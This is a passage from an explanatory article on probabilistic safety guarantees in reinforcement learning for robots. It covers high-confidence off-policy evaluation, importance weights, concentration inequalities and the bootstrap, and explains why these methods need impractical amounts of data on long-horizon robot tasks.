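# High-confidence reinforcement learning for robots: why probabilistic safety guarantees scale poorly and what has been done about it

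## High-confidence guarantees and what robots lack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. High-confidence reinforcement learning adds a statistical test that new behaviour must pass before it is used. Recorded data must show, with a stated probability, that the behaviour will perform at least as well as some required level. The methods first worked where trials are easy to run. In digital marketing, the setting of *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), every visitor to a website can supply another trial. Robots offer few trials, and a bad one can break the machine or hurt somebody. Roboticists have benefited much less from such tests than advertisers have, though they arguably need them more.

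### A robot with two gaits

The roboticist Scott Niekum gave several versions of a talk called *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics* from 2019 on. In it he showed a robot with a hand-coded walk of 19.5 centimetres per second. The best walk known reached 28. His challenge was to raise the robot's speed from 19.5 to 28 without it falling more often while it learns.

Each gait is a policy, a rule for choosing the robot's next action from what it observes. One attempt to cross the floor produces a trajectory, a record of states (joint angles, the tilt of the body), actions (motor commands) and rewards (say, the centimetres gained at each step). The total reward of a trajectory is its return, and some designers discount later rewards so that they count for less. The horizon is the number of decisions in one trajectory, which grows quickly for walking. In *Towards Probabilistically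 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran a humanoid robot's policy at 50 decisions per second in ten-second episodes, a horizon of 500.

Now suppose an engineer has a log of the old gait and a proposal for a new one. The old gait is called the behaviour policy because it produced the data, and the new gait, whose performance she wants to know, is the evaluation policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new gait's expected return from the old gait's log, before the robot has taken a step with the new gait. Because that estimate can be too high, she needs a high-confidence lower bound, which is a number computed from the data that lies at or below the true expected return with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ (delta) is the permitted probability of being wrong, often 0.05.

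### What the guarantee covers

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a procedure for choosing policies around such bounds. The user picks δ and a required level of performance, ρ₋. Writing ρ(π) for the expected return of a policy π, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee reads:

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ

In the experiments, δ was 0.05 and ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the chance of returning a policy worse than that baseline was at most 5 percent.

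The algorithm first splits the logged trajectories. It uses one fifth to search for a single candidate, the policy that looks best among those that seem likely to pass the test, and keeps the other four fifths only for the test. If the lower bound computed from the test data reaches ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test data are kept separate because testing many policies on the same data increases the chance of error. If two policies each have a 5 percent chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10 percent, and with thousands of policies the guarantee would become meaningless.

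The algorithm can keep its promise because it is allowed to return "No Solution Found". But an algorithm that refused every policy would also satisfy the inequality, so an algorithm can satisfy it without being useful to a roboticist. Usefulness in practice depends on how many trajectories the algorithm needs before it accepts a better policy. On Mountain Car, a simple simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It did with 900, and a refinement of the candidate search reduced that number to 400.

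δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a substandard policy, not the share of attempts in which the robot fails. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own log and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about fifty to end up with a substandard gait. A robot using a correctly approved gait might still fall on one attempt in ten. Thomas and colleagues use "safe" to describe what the data justify believing about a policy, whose actual performance is fixed. The 5 percent limit applies to each proposal separately, so an engineer who runs the procedure every week for a year takes that risk every week.

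### Safe, semi-safe, and the world staying the same

In this work, an algorithm is called "safe" if it meets the inequality above while assuming only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. Under this standard mathematical model of a task, what happens next follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the robot may see only part of the state. The guarantee must also hold for any setting of the algorithm's tuning parameters.

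An algorithm is semi-safe if it would be safe were one further assumption, which is reasonable but false, true. Whether an algorithm is safe or semi-safe depends on how it computes the lower bound. Using a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average can stray from the true mean, gives a safe algorithm because it requires no false assumption. Using Student's t-test or the bootstrap gives a semi-safe one. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only roughly true and only with plenty of data. The bootstrap approximates the uncertainty by recomputing the estimate on many resamples of the same data.

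Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of the false assumption by computing 95 percent lower bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail, 100,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The concentration inequality never produced a wrong bound, although the user had allowed an error rate of 5 percent. The t-test's error rate started below 5 percent and moved closer to it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent throughout. The concentration inequality is therefore far more cautious than the user requested, and it needs more data as a result. On Mountain Car, the bootstrap version could improve the policy with as few as 50 trajectories. The rate of wrongly approved policies there stayed below 0.6 percent for every version, so the false assumption did no visible harm, though the same result is not guaranteed on another task.

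Even the strict version relies on a large assumption, stationarity. The starting conditions, physics and rewards must be the same when the robot uses the new policy as when it recorded the log. Otherwise, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the guarantee is only approximate. They mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because customers change. Robots and their surroundings change too, as gears wear, batteries weaken and floors are waxed, and the algorithm has no step to detect these changes. When the changes are large, the stationarity assumption may be further from the truth than the normality assumption, and the distinction between safe and semi-safe then matters less than the names suggest.

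### A good average can hide many falls

The guarantee concerns expected return, which is an average over attempts. Whether it limits accidents depends entirely on how the designer defined the return.

Take the two gaits again and let the return be the distance covered in ten seconds. Suppose the old gait never falls and covers 195 centimetres. The new one covers 280 when it stays upright. When it falls, let it fall halfway, at 140 centimetres. (The speeds are Niekum's; the falls are invented for the example.)

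| Attempts in which the new gait falls | Average distance | Attempts without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 280 cm | 100% |
| 10% | 266 cm | 90% |
| 60% | 196 cm | 40% |

A new gait that makes the robot fall in six attempts out of ten still carries it one centimetre farther on average than the old gait. With enough data, the new gait would pass a high-confidence test, and correctly, because its average distance really is higher. Collecting more data would therefore not prevent it from passing.

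The remedy is to define the return as 1 for an attempt without a fall and 0 for an attempt with one. The expected return is then the probability of not falling, so a lower bound of 0.99 on it is also an upper bound of 1 percent on the probability of a fall. The gait in the table's second row has a true value of 0.90, so a test that required a lower bound of 0.99 would reject it with probability at least 1 − δ.

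Such an all-or-nothing return does not measure speed and gives a learning algorithm very little to go on. Mestres and colleagues found that a constraint in this form tended to stall training. They instead used a cost that accumulates step by step, but stressed that the two are not equivalent. Suppose the constraint allows an average of one unsafe step per 500-step episode. A robot that takes one unsafe step in every episode meets it, and so does a robot that is unsafe at every step of one episode in 500 and safe in the rest.

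A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the share of episodes that contain one. If the expected number is at most 0.05 per episode, then at most 5 percent of episodes contain an unsafe step, because each such episode contributes at least one. The reverse does not hold. A robot that lies on the floor for 100 steps in 1 percent of its episodes, and is safe in the rest, averages one unsafe step per episode, which is twenty times the limit. Limiting expected unsafe steps therefore protects people, but it also rules out policies that a direct limit on unsafe episodes would allow.

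Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2019), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, choose between performance measures by how much harm a single bad trial can do. Expected return suits a factory that cares about the percentage of correctly made parts. Where one attempt can injure somebody, they prefer measures based on the bad end of the distribution, such as value at risk, which is the loss not exceeded in a chosen share of cases, for example 95 percent. They add that some requirements about the order of events can be expressed in a reward function only if the designer enlarges the description of the state, and that others cannot be expressed in any reward function.

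### Proof from a model, and constraints met on average

Two other approaches are also called safe learning. Formal verification starts from a model of the robot and a precise specification of unsafe behavior, and proves that the policy never leads to such behavior, or bounds the probability that it does. This guarantee is stronger than any statistical one if the model is right, but that condition is hard to meet for robots. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a payload with an unknown mass distribution. Control theory has tools for such uncertainty, but adaptive control requires knowing the form of the uncertainty, and robust control works largely with linear systems and disturbances of known size. High-confidence methods can work without a model, but they need trajectories.

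The other approach puts the constraint into training. The algorithm maximises reward while trying to keep the expected total of some safety cost below a threshold. Brunke and colleagues rank constraints by strength, from those the robot always satisfies, to those it satisfies with a set probability, to those that training merely encourages. They put limits on expected total cost in the last and weakest group. Mestres and colleagues note that the usual algorithms for such training generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

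Their own algorithm comes with a theorem that does cover all of training, with high probability and up to a margin of error. They trained walking, squatting and crawling policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with far fewer safety violations than a standard algorithm trained on the same reward, and then transferred policies to the physical robot without further training. But the theorem requires a number of trial runs per update that grows with the number of parameters in the policy, which is very large for a neural network. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement or the one on step sizes, and that they had no tight bound on the bias in their estimates. The theorem therefore does not certify the resulting policies, although the training evidently worked well.

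### Niekum's diagnosis

In the abstract for a September 2019 talk at Brown University, Niekum called probabilistic guarantees critical before learning robots are deployed in the world. He wrote that high-confidence methods had succeeded where models were good and data plentiful, but that robotics remained hard.

His slides begin with several meanings of "safe". A self-driving car may provably never crash if some model holds. A trading program may have a bounded value at risk. An image classifier may resist poisoned data, an advertising policy may improve at every step with high probability, and a walking robot may try new gaits without falling over. Niekum proposed a definition that covers them all: "Safety = Correctness + Confidence". Correctness means meeting or exceeding some measure of performance, and confidence means a guarantee of correctness, possibly a probabilistic one. This usefully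 separates two kinds of failure. The robot that falls in 60 percent of its attempts and passes the test is a failure of correctness, since somebody chose the wrong measure, while approving a gait because of twenty lucky trials is a failure of confidence.

He then arranged the methods along a spectrum. Verification and the automatic construction of controllers from specifications are at one end, since they give guarantees but require perfect models. Popular learning algorithms that limit how far each update can move the policy are at the other end, since they are practical but give no guarantees. Concentration inequalities are in between, because they give probabilistic guarantees but need a lot of data. He kept both the definition and the spectrum in a later version of the slides.

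Niekum attributes this need for data to wasteful assumptions that researchers had accepted. He named four: that the best data for evaluating a policy come from running that same policy, that a biased model must give a biased estimate, that worst-case reasoning is the best available when the reward is unknown, and that demonstrations are independent random samples. If he is right, methods in the middle of the spectrum can need less data without losing their guarantees. The case against some of these assumptions is stronger than the case against others. In his slides on policy evaluation, Niekum describes the first gain in efficiency as "Better, but not good enough" and then asks whether semi-safe methods might suffice.

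### What robots lack

In 2019, Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris knew of no real robotics problem in which anyone had used probabilistic high-confidence bounds. They suspected the reason was the amount of data these methods need. The need for data is the first of several difficulties, and a robot usually faces more than one at a time.

Physical robots can collect only a few trajectories. If each walking attempt lasted ten seconds, collecting the 900 trajectories that the strict bound needed on Mountain Car would take two and a half hours of continuous walking, plus the time to pick the robot up and put it back after each attempt. Walking is also a far harder problem than Mountain Car. This difficulty is easy to overlook in simulation. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its safety certificates with the outcomes of ten million simulated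 trajectories per environment, a check that nobody can run on hardware.

Robot tasks have long horizons. Thomas and colleagues used trajectories of at most ten steps in their grid world, compared with 500 for the humanoid. Long trajectories are a problem because the bounds depend on importance weights, which compare the probability of a whole sequence of actions under the new policy with its probability under the old one.

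Many robot controllers are deterministic, meaning they always issue the same command in the same situation. A log from such a controller contains no evidence about any other command in that situation. Thomas and colleagues saw no problems as their policies approached determinism, but those policies always gave every action a nonzero probability.

The method of Thomas and colleagues requires every trajectory to be labelled with the behaviour policy that produced it, but that policy is often unknown. For example, when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, nobody can write down the probabilities with which they chose each movement.

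Robot dynamics are hard to model, sensors are noisy, and nearby people and machines move independently. A learned model could in principle replace missing trials, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) noted that existing model-based methods with high-confidence guarantees also needed large amounts of data and worked only in discrete settings, whereas joint angles and motor torques are continuous.

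Another difficulty is that some robots need a guarantee while they are still learning. A legged robot can practise while hanging from a support rig, so only the finished gait needs a guarantee, but a robot learning to handle something fragile needs one from the first attempt.

Sometimes there is no written reward. When someone shows a robot how to set a table, the log contains states and actions but no rewards, so there is no return to bound. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) addresses this case. Niekum considered it even harder than the others and said that very little work on it existed.

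## Bounding a policy from logged data, and why long tasks defeat the bound

Suppose the engineer with the old gait's log has a written reward and knows the probability with which the old gait chose each command. She can then compute a high-confidence lower bound for the new gait in two steps. First she turns each logged attempt into an estimate of the new gait's expected return. Then she works out how far the average of those estimates could lie above the true value. Neither step needs a model of the robot. Given enough data, the method works on tasks of about twenty decisions, but on tasks of several hundred it usually fails to give a useful bound.

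### Reweighting the log

Suppose that at some moment the old gait takes a long step with probability 0.1 and a short step with probability 0.9, while the new gait would take either with probability 0.5. Long steps then appear in the log one-fifth as often as they would under the new gait. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each logged long step a weight of 5 and each short step a weight of 5/9.

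An attempt contains many such choices, so she multiplies the ratios together. Write π_b for the behaviour policy (the old gait), π_e for the evaluation policy (the new one), and s_t and a_t for the state and action at decision t. The importance weight of a trajectory τ with T decisions is

w(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) multiplies this weight by the trajectory's return R(τ), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product, X = w(τ)R(τ), is the importance-weighted return.

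The method's main attraction is that the engineer can evaluate the new gait without knowing the robot's mass or the floor's friction, because the formula for the weight includes no physics. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the probability that the robot and floor respond as they did. The starting state and the responses have the same probabilities under both gaits, so they cancel when she divides one trajectory probability by the other. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), proves that the cancellation also holds when the sensors reveal only part of the state.

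To see that the estimate is right on average, sum over every trajectory that the old gait could produce:

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ|π_b) × [Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) R(τ) = ρ(π_e)

The old gait's probabilities cancel and leave the new gait's expected return, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires the old gait to have some chance of taking every action the new gait might take. If the old gait has no chance of taking one of these actions, the sum lacks the trajectories that contain it. Because returns are never negative, the missing terms can only make the estimate too low on average, so a lower bound computed from it remains valid.

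The probabilities in the log also have to be exact. If they were recorded low enough to make each ratio 1 percent too high, the weight over 500 decisions would be about 145 times too large. Such an overestimate could lead the engineer to approve a bad gait.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for any one log. In the example above, ten long steps in a row have a weight of 5¹⁰, nearly ten million, but the old gait takes ten in a row only once in ten billion attempts. Almost every log will lack such an attempt and give an estimate that is slightly too low, while a log with one will give an estimate that is far too high.

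Thomas measured a milder case in a simulated grid world with up to 100 decisions per trajectory. He evaluated a fairly good policy using 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. But about 70 percent of them were close to zero, and the largest was 68, although no actual return can exceed 1.

### Four bounds on the same average

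The second step is to put a lower bound on the true mean, given n weighted returns with average X̄. The standard tools are concentration inequalities, most of which depend on b, the largest possible weighted return.

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V:

ρ(π_e) ≥ X̄ − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

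The second formula divides b by roughly n rather than √n, so a large range loosens the bound less as data accumulate.

Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on a simplified Mountain Car with a horizon of 20. The behaviour policy was poor, and the evaluation policy was a version of it modified in the direction that should improve performance. The average weighted return over 100,000 trajectories was 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was of order 10⁹. They calculated this limit by assuming that the most extreme ratio of action probabilities occurred at all 20 decisions and that the trajectory still earned a return of 1. A ratio of 3 is enough to produce a limit of this size, since 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion.

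With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 0.0039b from the average, which is several million because b is so large. The Bernstein inequality subtracts about 0.000086b for the range, which is still more than 100,000. Both resulting bounds are correct but useless, because the expected return was already known to be at least zero. Reducing the subtraction to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ trajectories with Hoeffding's inequality and around 10¹¹ with the Bernstein inequality.

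Anderson's inequality avoids b altogether. Sort the weighted returns from smallest to largest as z₁, …, z_n and set z₀ = 0. Then

ρ(π_e) ≥ z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min{1, i/n + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)}

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The formula looks opaque, but it amounts to replacing a small share of the largest values with zero and averaging what is left. The share is the square root in the formula, here 0.43 percent, or about 430 of the 100,000 trajectories. Doing so lowered the figure from 0.191 to 0.055. About 70 percent of the estimated value of the new policy therefore came from fewer than one trajectory in two hundred.

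The fourth bound, which Thomas and colleagues devised for this problem, keeps those trajectories but limits how much each can contribute. Choose a cap c and replace every weighted return X with Y, the smaller of X and c. Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. And since no Y exceeds c, the Bernstein inequality now applies with c in place of b:

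ρ(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n)

Here Ȳ and V_Y are the average and sample variance of the capped values. The general form of the theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory.

A cap that is too low removes much of the new policy's value, while one that is too high increases the amount subtracted for the range. On the Mountain Car data, the best cap was around 100, where the amount subtracted for the range is less than 0.01. Setting the cap to the largest possible value gives the ordinary Bernstein bound.

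The engineer must not try several caps on the data and keep the one that gives the highest bound, because the theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the values it is applied to. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using 5% of the trajectories. They use the mean and variance of this sample to predict the bound that the remaining data would give for each possible cap. They then take the cap with the highest prediction and compute the real bound once, on the other 95%. They call this method ad hoc. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside 20% instead, because a badly chosen cap hurts most when data are scarce.

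| Bound | What determines the subtraction | 95% lower bound (average 0.191) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by n, and the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | The largest values actually in the log | 0.055 |
| Truncated | The chosen cap and the variance after capping | 0.154 |

The truncated bound is easily the best here. Unlike Anderson's inequality, it also doesn't require all the trajectories to come from one behaviour policy, so a laboratory that has adjusted its robot's gait several times could use all its old logs.

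Even so, after 100,000 trajectories of only 20 decisions each, the bound of 0.154 is 0.037 below the average. Suppose the engineer uses the all-or-nothing return for falls and requires a lower bound of 0.99. With the same shortfall, a gait that never falls would have a bound of about 0.96, so she would reject it. A shortfall that matters little for comparing two average speeds can be far too large for certifying that a failure is rare.

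### What 500 decisions do to the weights

The horizon enters these formulas through the weights. The following calculation shows how; it is an illustration and not a measurement from any robot.

A motor receives one command per decision. The old gait draws each command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The new gait uses the same σ, but its mean is 0.2σ higher in every state. The two distributions overlap so much that a single command gives almost no information about which gait produced it.

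The average weight under the old gait is always 1, so the variance of the weight is its second moment (the average of its square) minus 1. For a single decision, the second moment is exp(0.2²) = exp(0.04), or about 1.04. The second moments multiply across decisions, so a trajectory of T decisions has a second moment of exp(0.04T). If seven joints each receive an independent command that differs in the same way, the exponent is seven times as large.

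| Decisions | Second moment, one joint | Second moment, seven joints |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 270 |
| 500 (ten seconds at 50 per second) | 5 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

With one joint and 20 decisions, reweighting roughly doubles the amount of data the engineer needs. With 500 decisions, if the new gait always earned a return of 1, she would need about 5 × 10¹⁰ attempts to estimate that value with a standard error of 0.1. At ten seconds per attempt, the robot would have to walk for more than 15,000 years.

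This is because the old gait often behaves like the new one for a moment, but almost never for a full ten seconds. With one joint and 500 decisions, a typical attempt has a weight of about 0.00005 with the old gait and would have a weight of about 22,000 with the new one. The old gait produces a weight that large about once in 260,000 attempts, or once a month if the robot walks without a break. With seven joints, it does so about once in 10³² attempts.

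Truncation helps considerably in the one-joint case, but it cannot make up for the missing attempts. With a cap of 22,000 and five million attempts, the truncated lower bound on the success rate of a gait that never fails would be about 0.47. Collecting those attempts would take nineteen months of continuous walking instead of fifteen millennia, but the engineer would have shown only that the gait succeeds at least about half the time.

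She could instead propose a smaller change, but keeping the second moment at 2.2 over 500 decisions would limit the shift in the mean to 0.04σ, or about 0.015σ with seven joints. The permitted shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the number of decisions and the number of joints. A robot that has to go from 19.5 to 28 centimetres per second would probably need a great many steps of that size, each with its own test and its own δ. She could also make the old gait noisier, since a larger σ brings the two distributions closer together relative to their spread. But the robot would then have to collect its data with jittering motors, and it may well fall more often.

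Thomas found the same failure in a simulation. In his grid world, he used data from a mediocre policy to evaluate a nearly optimal one, again with up to 100 decisions. The better policy followed one particular trajectory about half the time, going to a favourable square and choosing "down" until time ran out. The mediocre policy chose "down" on that square with probability 0.34, but it had to do so nearly a hundred times in a row to produce the same trajectory. The probability that it would produce the whole trajectory was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

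The better policy's true expected return was about 0.97, and roughly half of it came from that one trajectory, which never appeared in the data. The estimate stayed far too low. It jumped whenever a somewhat similar trajectory appeared, then fell again as ordinary ones accumulated. This problem was hard to detect from the data alone, because a sample without the rare trajectories also lacks the enormous values that would reveal the true variance.

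The estimate usually errs on the safe side. When the important trajectories are missing, the lower bound is too low and the engineer keeps her old gait. This depends on reweighting successes rather than falls. If she gave falls a value of 1 and reweighted those to estimate the probability of a fall, the missing trajectories would make the new gait look safer than it is.

A long task can still work with a favourable pair of policies. The random policy in Thomas's first test gave an excellent estimate at a horizon of 100. His nearly optimal policy also supplied good data for evaluating a slightly more deterministic version of itself, because the trajectories likely under the new version were already common. Estimates in the opposite direction were poor because the more deterministic policy rarely strayed from its usual actions, and each time it did, the weight became very large. The engineer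 therefore needs an old gait that often does what the new one would do throughout the task.

### Policies without randomness

If the new gait is deterministic, its command in a given state might be a torque of exactly 3.1416 newton-metres. The old gait drew its commands from a continuous range, so the chance that it ever issued that exact torque is zero. The new gait would therefore never give any of the logged commands in the states where they were recorded, which makes the numerator of every ratio, and hence every weight, zero.

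The engineer's estimate is then zero for any deterministic gait, no matter how much data she collects. Her lower bound is still valid, because the expected return cannot be negative, but she can't use it to tell a good gait from a bad one.

This problem does not arise when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. We can evaluate a deterministic policy that always chooses "left" using the logged trajectories in which the old policy chose "left" throughout, provided there are some. That is why Thomas and colleagues could let their policies become nearly deterministic in Mountain Car and the grid world, but their result does not carry over to motor torques, which vary continuously.

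One response is to add a little noise to the new gait so that its weights are no longer zero. The guarantee then applies only to the noisy version, and the engineer needs a separate argument that removing the noise does no harm. Making the noise small also brings the problem back. If the new gait has the same mean command as the old one but half the standard deviation, the second moment of the weight is about 1.5 per decision, which compounds to roughly 3,900 after 20 decisions and nearly 10⁹⁰ after 500. The engineer therefore couldn't use the old log to evaluate even a change that only steadied the robot's existing gait.

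If the old gait was the deterministic one, the new gait can earn nonzero weights only by issuing the same commands.

### Searching for a policy that will pass

So far the engineer has had one proposed gait to judge. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues also use the log to find a policy to test. They choose a single candidate using one fifth of the trajectories and test it on the rest.

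Separate test data is especially necessary with importance weights, because a policy can score well just by giving high probability to the actions in the few luckiest logged attempts, and a thorough search will find such a policy.

For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the search data to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. If the predicted bound is below the required level ρ₋, it becomes the policy's score, which steers the search towards policies that might pass the test. Otherwise, the score is the policy's estimated performance, calculated with a version of importance sampling that is slightly biased but has lower variance. This bias doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

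With few trajectories, the search tends to choose a candidate that looks excellent on the search data and then fails the test. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues keep the candidate close to the initial policy π₀ by mixing the two:

μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s)

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy chooses an action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy can choose it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the search data and checking the result on the rest. This refinement reduced the number of trajectories needed on Mountain Car from 900 to 400.

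Mixing also keeps the weights smaller, though not enough for a long task. With two equally likely actions and α = 0.1, the mixed policy can raise an action's probability only from 0.5 to 0.55, a ratio of 1.1. The largest possible weight is about 7 over 20 decisions and about 5 × 10²⁰ over 500.

### Results on short tasks

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on three simulated problems: a grid world with 16 squares and four possible moves, a version of Mountain Car almost the same as the one in their evaluation study, and an advertising task built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

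Given a fixed batch of 5,000 Mountain Car trajectories, every version of the algorithm found an optimal policy. In most experiments, however, the algorithm repeatedly collected some trajectories, tried to improve the policy, and used any approved policy to collect the next group. These experiments used up to 1,400 trajectories in the grid world, 900 on Mountain Car and 3,000 in the advertising task. The collection schedule for the advertising task was chosen so that the results would include the point at which the strict bound allowed a change.

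Repeating the batch algorithm improved the results. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and either of the less strict bounds (Student's t-test or the bootstrap), the batch algorithm reached a normalised return of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86. Better policies collect more relevant data, which tightens the bounds on still better policies.

But the repeated version gives up part of the strict guarantee. It reuses old test trajectories, even though they influenced which policies it ran and therefore which data shaped the later candidates. With the truncated bound, it is strictly safe only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argued that the bound was conservative enough to far outweigh this error. Their results support this, at least on these problems, because the algorithm never wrongly approved a policy in the grid world or the advertising task.

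This was an advance over conservative policy iteration, whose analysis also shows steady improvement. The older method would have needed more trajectories than the whole grid-world experiment contained to make a single change.

Unlike ten seconds of humanoid walking, all three tasks had only a few possible actions and lasted no more than a few dozen decisions. This kept the importance weights small enough for the available data to give a useful bound.

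### Why advertisers had enough data

The advertising study in Thomas and colleagues' evaluation paper shows most clearly how much data a useful bound can require. They built a simulator using real data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had several hundred thousand visitors a day. The simulator described each visitor with 31 numbers. At each of 20 decisions, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement and earned a reward of 1 if the visitor clicked.

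Only about 0.38 percent of a random policy's decisions led to a click, so most trajectories had a return of zero and gave the algorithm very little information. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. A reinforcement learning algorithm had produced a new policy that averaged about 0.086, a 12 percent improvement.

With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better. Thomas and colleagues noted that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify switching policies. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5 percent. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

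The bound does not always need 2 million trajectories. The improvement experiments needed only thousands in a similar task, but they used another company's data, and the algorithm could choose a candidate policy that was predicted to pass. The evaluation study instead applied the bound to whatever policy somebody else proposed. Thomas's dissertation also reports a guaranteed improvement in an advertising simulator from 100,000 trajectories, using a separate weight for each reward.

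Still, a large website can supply even 2 million trajectories. With 300,000 visitors a day, this would take about a week if each visitor provided one complete trajectory, which is an optimistic assumption because a trajectory can contain 20 advertising decisions. Visitors arrive in parallel and mostly do not affect one another. The software that selects the advertisements can record the exact probability of each choice, and with only two actions, a little randomness is enough to try both. A badly chosen advertisement usually loses at most a click.

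A single robot making ten-second attempts would have to walk nonstop for 231 days to record 2 million trajectories, and each would contain 500 decisions instead of 20. An advertiser whose bound is slightly too low can wait another week for more data, but a robot would need months of extra walking, which would put the stationarity assumption in doubt.

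## Getting tighter estimates from the same amount of data

An engineer with one robot has to learn more from each attempt than an advertiser does. She can accept a less cautious bound, use estimates that vary less from log to log, or choose the data-collecting policy more carefully. All three help on short tasks. On tasks of several hundred decisions, the most promising estimates come from learned value functions, whose errors are much harder to bound.

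### Resampling the log

The simplest way to get a less cautious bound is the percentile bootstrap. It draws n values at random, with replacement, from the n weighted returns in the log, so some attempts can appear more than once and others not at all, and then averages them. This is repeated 2,000 times, and the 100th lowest average serves as the 95 percent lower bound. The method assumes that these averages scatter around the log's average roughly as the averages of fresh logs would scatter around the true expected return.

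Thomas and colleagues used a refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which changes the percentile that the engineer reads off the sorted list. It needs two corrections. The first, z₀, depends on whether the resampled averages are centred on the original average X̄. She finds the share of them below X̄ and converts it into a position on the standard normal curve, which is 0 if the share is exactly half. The second, a, measures skew. She leaves out each attempt in turn, records the average yᵢ of the others, and writes ȳ for the mean of all the yᵢ. Then

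a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 × [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^1.5)

and the percentile to read is

Φ(z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. If both corrections are zero, the formula gives the 5th percentile as before. With 20 values from a moderately skewed distribution, each correction is typically about 0.05, and the formula gives roughly the 8th percentile, hence a higher bound.

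The bootstrap's error rate stayed near the permitted 5 percent on artificial data drawn from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because its upper tail is similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the similarity is weak for long tasks. The gamma distribution has a skewness (the usual measure of lopsidedness) of 1.4. In the earlier example of a motor whose commands shift by a fifth of a standard deviation, the weights have a skewness of 4.7 after 20 decisions and about 10¹³ after 500. The test is therefore good evidence for the bootstrap on short tasks but provides little evidence about how it performs on long ones.

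The bootstrap has no guarantee for any finite amount of data because a resample can contain only what the log contains. Suppose a gait falls in 5 percent of attempts, and an engineer records 20 attempts with that same gait, so that every weight is 1. About 36 percent of such logs contain no fall. Every resample of such a log also contains no fall, so the percentile lower bound on the probability of staying upright is 1. The true probability is 0.95, so the bound is too high about 36 percent of the time, although the engineer permitted an error rate of only 5 percent. The refined version does not help, since its formula for a then divides zero by zero. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would have given a bound of 0.86 after 20 attempts without a fall.

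Thomas and colleagues defended the method by pointing out that medical researchers routinely use it to analyse their results. That is a fair reason to trust it with ordinary measurements, but few medical measurements have tails as heavy as those of importance weights.

### Weights that vary less

Ordinary importance sampling adds up the weighted returns and divides by the number of attempts. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

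estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is a weighted average of the robot's observed returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1, unlike a single weighted return.

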